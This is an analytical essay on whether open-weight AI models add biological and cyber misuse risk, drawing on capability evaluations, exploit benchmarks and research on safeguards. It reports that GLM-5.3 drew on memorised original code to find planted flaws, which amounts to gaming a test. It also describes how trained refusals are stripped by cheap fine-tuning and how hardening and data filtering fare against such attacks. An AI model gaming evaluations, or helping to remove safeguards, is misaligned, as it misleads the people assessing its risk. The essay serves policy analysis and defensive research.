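Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss, and some are released with weaker safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released less cautiously than its successor, GLM-5.3. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI judged its overall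 abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

A refusal rate of zero means that a misuser needs no skill at removing safeguards. With gpt-oss, someone had to retrain the model first, although one person could do this and share the result. The refusal rate does not measure how much harm a model can do, and many people who ask dual-use questions are students or vaccine researchers who ought to get an answer.

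The closed models show where open weights may soon be. Anthropic sorts biological and chemical risk into two levels. Anthropic defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In 2026 the company placed one model after another in the first category but not the second, and it did not always sound sure:

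| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Not reached; only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Not reached |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its assessment of Opus 5.5 on the model's failure to improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic has also updated that threshold, which covers new biological and chemical weapons, as part of changes to its safety policy listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

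The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from an expert exercise, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the scenario's 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reading the literature and running analyses but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

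So the newest models save experts a great deal of time but do not yet supply expert judgement. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic's evaluations, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained that the company had never said what score would count as crossing it. He also doubted that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Both criticisms seem fair. If nobody knows in advance which result would change the decision, it is easy to treat each modest improvement as acceptable.

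The judgement most relevant to open weights came earlier, in June, when Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An open-weight model of the same ability would pose the same risk once someone removed its refusals. If the general lag of four to eight months between closed and open models holds for biology, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5 would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027, and one may already exist. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and well-resourced groups are also the most likely to have their own experts. But its judgement is the clearest public statement by a developer that a current frontier model would add to biological risk if anyone could run it without safeguards.

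For now, Anthropic relies on controls that depend on keeping the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can also adjust its safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the model had been refusing too much harmless work. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

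### Is attack faster than defence?

Estimates of how much a model helps attackers do not cover what defenders could do in response. Amodei fears that attackers could prepare a virus quickly while defences take years, which assumes that the attackers could work from "widely available materials". In the July statement that Anthropic published, his example of slow defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. He offered this gap in speed as a possibility for testers to examine before a release, not as an established fact.

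The COVID-19 timeline partly supports him. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, and vaccinating billions of people took well over another year. AI could do little to shorten the design stage, which was already the quickest. Most of the time went on trials, factories and distribution, which better models can speed up only to a limited extent. COVID-19 was also a relatively easy case, because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses.

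But a vaccine is one of the last defences to arrive, and some others work before anyone falls ill. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. An attacker with flawless advice from a model could still fail at this point. Screening therefore weakens Amodei's premise that the materials are widely available, and it works equally well whether the advice came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

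Screening has gaps, however. Many countries do not require it, so a customer whom one company rejects may find another that does not screen. Because screening relies on comparison with known threats, it is also weaker against new ones, which are the danger that Anthropic's second threshold describes. It helps most against the CB-1 attacker, who follows a known recipe, and perhaps least against the CB-2 attacker.

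Surveillance, such as testing sewage or sequencing samples from hospital patients, can make an outbreak much smaller, though it does not prevent an attack. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner has doubled six fewer times and infected 1/64 as many people. Isolation and contact tracing might contain 100 cases but would be overwhelmed by 6,400. Masks and better ventilation also help, and they do not need redesigning for each new virus.

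Amodei's asymmetry is therefore most convincing for a new and highly contagious virus that spreads before anyone notices it. It is much weaker for anthrax or botulinum toxin, which do not spread from person to person the way influenza does. Even in the worst case, the attacker's advantage depends on how well a country has prepared, which is why Tse and colleagues count societal resilience as part of a model's risk. Most of these preparations take years, so delaying an open release by a few months would not give a country time to build a vaccine factory. It might give a government time to tighten DNA screening, if it had the rules ready and wanted to use the delay.

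### Would a small attack come first?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that a government might not need to act in advance if it could count on a warning. He thinks that societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once a small one has happened, as after 9/11 and COVID-19. He concludes that campaigners should save their influence for threats whose first disaster would leave no time to react. He does not count terrorists with chatbots among these threats, but he does count a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

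Alexander's evidence is that bioterrorists are mostly incompetent. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that someone's anthrax letters will then kill two people instead of one, and that the government will panic and ban everything. He finds it implausible that attackers could wipe out whole towns week after week while the government did nothing.

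Alexander thinks the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first AI-aided attack would then be catastrophic.

In a simple model, let λ be the number of attempts a year, T the length of the interval in years, and q the chance that an attempt both attracts attention and is traced to AI. If attempts happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of no warning is e^(−λqT). With two attempts a year, a q of 50% and an interval of one year, this probability is 37%. If progress shortens the interval to three months, it rises to 78%. With ten attempts a year and a one-year interval, it falls below 1%. These inputs are guesses, but the results show that the disagreement is mainly about how often people try and how fast models improve.

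Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which raises λ. That is plausible, since more people would probably try an attack if a model made it look easier. He adds that AI-aided hacking will alarm the public even if no biological attack does. A wave of hacking might bring restrictions on open weights, but a government could also respond with software security rules that do nothing about biological viruses.

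His own figures raise a difficulty that he does not discuss. If the typical attack kills nobody, doubling its death toll makes no difference, and a failed attack that came slightly closer to succeeding will not frighten a government. Investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped. A company with a closed model can search its records for the suspect's questions, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no record outside their own computer. In the simple model, q is therefore probably lower for open weights, which are the models the warning is meant to cover.

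Tests on closed models can give a warning before anyone is harmed. Closed models usually reach a given level of ability first, so these tests can show what open-weight models will be able to do some months later. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5 is arguably a warning of this kind. Such a warning is much less likely than a death to persuade a legislature to act, but a ban passed after a death can stop only future releases, because the model that helped the attacker cannot be recalled.

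## Testing the risk of cyber misuse

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so researchers can let a model attempt a whole one on a practice network instead of guessing its abilities from its answers to test questions. Biological attacks are very rare, but criminals break into companies every day without help from AI, so a published model would add to harm that already exists. Defenders can also usually fix a software flaw much sooner than they could develop a vaccine, sometimes with the same model that found the flaw.

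### From single tasks to whole networks

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, such as breaking a code or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 of them to compare older and newer models. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight require at least ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Testers can easily run many such tasks, which makes the average scores fairly precise. But a model that does well on separate tasks may be unable to combine its skills or follow a plan for hours.

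Exploit tests measure a more dangerous ability. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic tests finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits separately. Claude Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but Anthropic worried most that the model could also turn them into the parts of an attack and combine those parts. This was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model's release.

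ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model receives the flawed software and the fix, so it does not have to find the vulnerability itself. It earns credit for 16 kinds of progress, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution (making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses). A model can therefore score quite well without completing an exploit.

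Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole operation. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps that build on one another, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and the network's designers have deliberately left a route through it. Nobody defends the network, it has no defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes the attack can therefore attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but it might fail against a bank whose security staff are watching.

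A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on another. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 detected vulnerabilities roughly as well as Mythos. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The ranking of the leading closed models also changes with the test. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by about 5 points on a collection of hacking puzzles but trailed it by more than 16 on ExploitBench.

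### How far open-weight models trailed in July 2026

The lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

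The new figure is for the best open-weight model of the time, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier.

V4 Pro was much cheaper to run than the other models, though. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who runs the weights privately would pay for computing power instead, so these prices are only a rough guide.

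UK AISI has few ranges, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, and the testers could not tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain such a long task. They also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it was. The biggest uncertainty was about the future, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had ever seen, both in April 2026, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

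CAISI used different tests and reached a similar estimate. It found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, although its general abilities were closer to those of a model six months older. An open-weight model's general lag can therefore overstate how far behind it is in hacking. In individual cases there may be no lag. The security blog dualuse found that GLM-5.1, an earlier model, beat Opus 4.6 on ten private scenarios built around flaws its testers had discovered. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn the larger studies, but an attacker needs a model that works on one target, regardless of its average performance.

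Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further, though not by as much as its general reputation suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench because it could do much of the preparatory work for an exploit, but it never finished one by achieving arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. The leading models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

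Yet K3 did complete the whole range in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. How much this difference matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker with K3's success rate of one in ten would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At six in ten, three attempts would be enough. If the model is cheap enough, 22 attempts could cost less than three with an expensive one. On a defended network, however, repeated failures would probably attract attention, which gives a reliable model an advantage that the range doesn't measure. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

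The comparisons also overstate how useful the closed models are to criminals. The institutes turned off the filters that normally run around the American models to measure the models' maximum ability. An ordinary attacker gets those models with the filters on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. K3 might therefore have been more useful to someone without special access than a closed model that could outperform it in the tests.

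### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two weeks before it was due to publish the weights. The scores below come from different testers, who may not have set up ExploitBench the same way, so small gaps between scores mean little.

| Model | Announced | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
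| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) lists Z.ai's other results, which show the same difference between finding flaws and using them. On CyberGym, which tests how well models can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitGym, which counts the exploit tasks a model completes in six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247.

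A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a September finding by Anthropic that GLM-5.3, the newest model from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. In the original paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was very good at building exploits from start to finish without human help. They concluded that its release with only weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though it could also help defenders.

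Anthropic has a commercial interest in making an open-weight rival look dangerous, but other results make the comparison with Mythos Preview credible for exploit development. Z.ai has an interest in being thought harmless, yet the ExploitBench score it reported for GLM-5.3 is within three points of the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

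There is less evidence that GLM-5.3 can match it over a long operation. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but that it still trailed the leading models. Irregular saw similar progress begin among closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

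Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests of how well models find software flaws. Its researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on the original code, which it had memorized in training. A model that can compare the altered program with the original may do much worse on private software it has never seen. Irregular had noticed the same thing in closed models, so the problem makes absolute scores less reliable more than it does rankings.

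According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Z.ai wrote that cyber ability developed faster than it had expected, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. Either way, a group with comparable skill and computing power might have made a similar improvement to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in June. This is a strong practical reason to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make of it, as Tse and colleagues recommend, since GLM-5.2's own score gave little idea of what two months of further training would produce.

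The House committees conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but the new lag is not much shorter. Mythos Preview appeared in April and the weights of GLM-5.3 were due at the end of August, between four and five months later, which is within AISI's range of four to seven. The length of the lag matters less than the fact that an open-weight model reproduced the April jump, which AISI had been unwilling to predict in July.

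Closed models also improved in the meantime. By Z.ai's own figures, Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, scored nearly 24 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and completed almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks. If the lag AISI reported holds, an open-weight model could match the cyber skills of Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. That model would probably still trail the frontier, because Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

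### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have noticed open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a consultant at GuidePoint Security who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions are evidence only of interest. Axios also reported that in August researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That is evidence of use, but governments have suffered serious attacks for decades, and an "open-source agent" can be a program that sends its requests to a closed model.

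In the most serious case so far, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call the breaches an early warning. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The tool came from China and ran on a DeepSeek model.

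These facts don't show whether the breaches depended on published weights. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models through an API, and the tool could have used either. If the attacker used the API, DeepSeek could have noticed the attack and closed the account, and the breaches would then be a reason to demand better supervision of hosted models. Open weights removed a chance to stop the attack only if the attacker ran the model privately or through a provider that did not monitor its use.

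The model's contribution also matters. The breaches came in quick succession, which could be because the attacker used AI to work on many targets at once, or because all the banks shared software with the same weakness. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence that attackers did something they could not do before. Here, investigators would need to show that the attacker lacked the skill or time to do the work with older tools, and that a closed model would have refused or failed.

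Even if the model did turn out to be essential, the case for restricting frontier weights would be weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek's models were not at the frontier, as V4 Pro's results in AISI's study showed. If such a model was enough, a rule covering only the most capable new models would not have prevented the breaches. Such a rule might prevent worse breaches of better-defended targets, but the banks would have gained more from fixing whatever let the attacker in.

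### Who gains when both sides have the model

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". The argument has force in cybersecurity. A company can examine its own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and can search a program for flaws before releasing it. Once the company fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is protected from it, even if they do not use AI themselves. If models eventually find nearly all the flaws they are capable of finding, defenders could use them to leave attackers few flaws to exploit.

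Fixing a flaw takes time after it is found. Someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. In April 2026, 99% of the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Most had been found only weeks earlier, so the figure does not mean that the software's owners had ignored them. The number of known vulnerabilities kept growing. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's security partners used the model to find more than 10,000 in critical software. Z.ai has listed another 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, an average of nine per project, and volunteers maintain many projects of this kind.

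Confirming reports can also be slow. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed only nine new flaws. If each check took half an hour, confirming one flaw would take about 42 hours. Newer models can do some of the checking, but attackers have less to check than maintainers because they need only one flaw that works and can ignore any result that looks unpromising. A maintainer who skips a report may miss the flaw that matters.

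A model that is good at building exploits also makes slow installation of updates more dangerous. A published update reveals the flaw in the old version, and ExploitBench measures roughly how well a model can exploit that knowledge. If a hospital takes 30 days to install an update and attackers need 45 days to build an exploit, the hospital is never exposed to it. If a model cuts the attackers' time to three days, the hospital is exposed for 27 days. Giving the hospital the same model does not help unless it also installs updates faster, and the delay may come from old equipment, too few staff or the need to keep machines running for patients.

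Whether a powerful model helps attackers or defenders more depends on the system. Browsers and phones that update themselves within days will probably become safer when both sides have such a model. Hospitals, factories and home routers with old software may become less safe, at least for some years. A single verdict for attackers or defenders hides the fact that the people who benefit from an open release are often not the people it harms. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the model lent credibility to both sides of the debate over open weights, as we would expect if each side is right about different systems.

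A delay of a few months helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology, because it is long enough to fix a lot of software. For this reason, UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. But defenders benefit only if they can use the stronger model during the delay and install the fixes before it ends.

Much of the defensive benefit does not require published weights. Z.ai released its list of 2,436 vulnerabilities on the day it announced GLM-5.3, before anyone could download the model, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. Anthropic's partners found their 10,000 vulnerabilities through limited access to a closed model. If a release deserves credit only for preventing harm that defenders could not have prevented without it, none of these discoveries counts in favour of publishing the weights.

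Some defenders need a model they can run themselves. Their work can involve private code, logs and vulnerability reports that they cannot easily send outside their own systems, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains. A hosted model may also refuse legitimate requests because defensive work closely resembles an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models refused to help.

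Withholding the newest weights would not necessarily leave these defenders with weaker models than the criminals they face, because a criminal without access to a closed model would be limited to the same open-weight models. Defenders would fall behind only against someone with a better model, such as an intelligence service that has its own or a hacker who has found a way around a closed model's safeguards. An older open-weight model may not be enough against such serious opponents. But an organisation that runs its own model must also control who uses it, keep records and watch for misuse, since no provider will do so. A bank or a large technology company can probably manage that, but probably not a small hospital that already struggles to install updates.

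## Checking whether safeguards survive release

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model has to do its own monitoring, and a criminal with a copy won't do any. Once the weights are public, the only lasting protection a developer can provide is whatever it built into them. The misuse argument depends on this protection failing, and researchers have tested whether it does.

### What each safeguard depends on

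| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, monitoring and bans | Contact between the developer and the user | Gone, unless a hosting company does the same job |
| Filters on requests and answers | Control of the software around the model | Any user can switch them off |
| Trained refusals | Weights that nobody has altered | Work until someone trains them away |
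| Missing knowledge | A model that never learned the dangerous material | Works until someone teaches the model or hands it the material |

Some developers publish filters alongside their weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially disable these filters. Tse and colleagues still see some value in them, because they prevent accidental misuse and give honest companies a starting point for their own safety systems. Companies that host open-weight models can also check their customers, though anyone who controls the hardware can avoid these checks.

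Some models have few safeguards for an attacker to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology or offensive cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, The Next Web reported.

### The price of removing refusals

Training a model to refuse a request does not make it forget the answer, so further training can bring the answer back.

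*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 trials of each attack on each model. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack met this condition and raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

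The condition matters because tampering can make a model much less capable. When the researchers dropped it and maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model will comply with almost any request but probably can't help much. In a preliminary test, larger models were no safer. Under the same kind of attack, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

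Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a round of adjustments to the weights, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. These figures can hardly apply to a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs a cluster of chips just to run, and Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to alter the largest models. But only one group has to pay for the fine-tuning and share the result. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

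### Training a model to resist tampering

If ordinary refusals can be removed this easily, a developer might try to train ones that are harder to remove. One approach is to simulate an attempt to remove the safeguards, adjust the weights so that the attempt works less well, and repeat this many times.

Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened, then applied seven hardening methods to three models. None of the hardened models withstood the full set of attacks. In one of the five existing versions, a method called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but that model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Two other methods pushed Llama models below 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, roughly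 what guessing would achieve, and attackers could still make them comply with harmful requests.

The defences worked better against weak attacks. When the attack used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples, a method called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a strong attack, every hardened model in this experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who tested only the weak attack could therefore honestly report that the defence worked very well.

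Something similar seems to have happened across the field. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers tend to break even the best defences within several hundred training steps.

In cybersecurity, even refusals that nobody could remove would be a flawed safeguard, because they would also block defenders' requests that look like an attacker's.

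### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter checked every document against a list of biological terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so the filter kept them. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A gentler version, used late in training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

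The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after their initial training. Tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense showed no loss of ability.

This attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, that is roughly $100, so the cost of computing would not stop an attacker, but the difficulty of assembling the material might. The material came from a research collection that, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to produce and was deliberately limited to fairly harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues think a dangerous collection could be much harder to assemble.

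An obstacle of that size would stop most individuals, but not the attacker OpenAI imagined in its gpt-oss study, who had millions of dollars to spend on computing. Not every attacker has to retrain the model, either. If one group spends $200,000 on retraining and 1,000 people download the result, the cost averages $200 per download.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when also given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

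How much this weakness matters depends on the task. Copying an answer out of the right abstract is easy, but a weapons project also needs someone to find the right papers and notice what they leave out, and human beginners are bad at that. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a field is equally bad at searching its literature. If a search engine can find the material, the attacker could also have found it without the model.

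There are other reasons for caution. The models were small and answered questions about harmless related biology, whereas a capable agent might plan an experiment. The filter's list of terms and the attack material came from the same collection, and the test covered the same subjects. A real developer has to guess which knowledge is dangerous, and a test based on the same guess would not reveal any dangerous knowledge the developer had overlooked.

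Filtering has not always worked, either. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. They suspect how the filtering is done matters a great deal, but model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed. Filtering also seems to suit facts better than attitudes. Removing virology papers deprives a model of precise information that few other documents contain, but a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, almost anywhere in its training data.

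### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering a model's training data withholds dangerous knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but for frontier models that would be far too expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), most of them from the company AE Studio and two from Anthropic, propose a cheaper solution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learned from all the training text on virology, while the shared core learned from only about half of it. The developer can later delete the module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model for approved users.

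The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Further experiments covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues measured what a model knew about a subject by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = T(error of the tested model) / T(final error of an ordinary model)

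Here T(e) is the number of training steps an ordinary model needs to reduce its prediction error on that subject to e. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Removing a module does not reduce the ratio to zero, presumably because any competent model can predict much of a virology paper from its grammar and general vocabulary.

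Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, at a fifth of the cost of training the five separate models needed for comparison. The figures from a smaller experiment with children's stories, in which the "dangerous" subjects were harmless themes such as alien encounters, show the pattern:

| Method | Kept core material | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
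| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Erasing topics from a finished model | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules slightly reduced general ability, while fine-tuning could reverse almost everything achieved by erasing a topic after training. Modules had a clear advantage over filtering when the team labelled only half of the training data for the 800-million-parameter model. Deleting them still reduced the average ratio for the removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which let the unlabelled material into the core. This is encouraging because nobody can label all the text on the internet correctly.

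Roland and colleagues tested a much weaker attack than *Deep Ignorance* did, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data or computing power. Modules therefore matched filtering against a modest attacker, but it is not yet known how they would perform against a determined one.

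The cyber results are the hardest to interpret. The cyber module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary programming code stayed in the core. The team measured how well the model predicted such papers, but didn't test whether it could break into computer systems. A brilliant programmer who had never read a security paper could still find flaws in software, and a model might too. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate skills that overlap this much.

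GLM-5.3's extra cyber skills came from post-training, so filtering its pretraining data would not necessarily have prevented them. The modular experiments did not include post-training. For now, lasting safeguards have some experimental support in biology but very little in cybersecurity, where there is more direct evidence that open-weight models help attackers.

### What researchers cannot yet do

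Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, which cover a model's whole life from the choice of training data to tracking copies after release. These seem the most important for deciding whether to publish:

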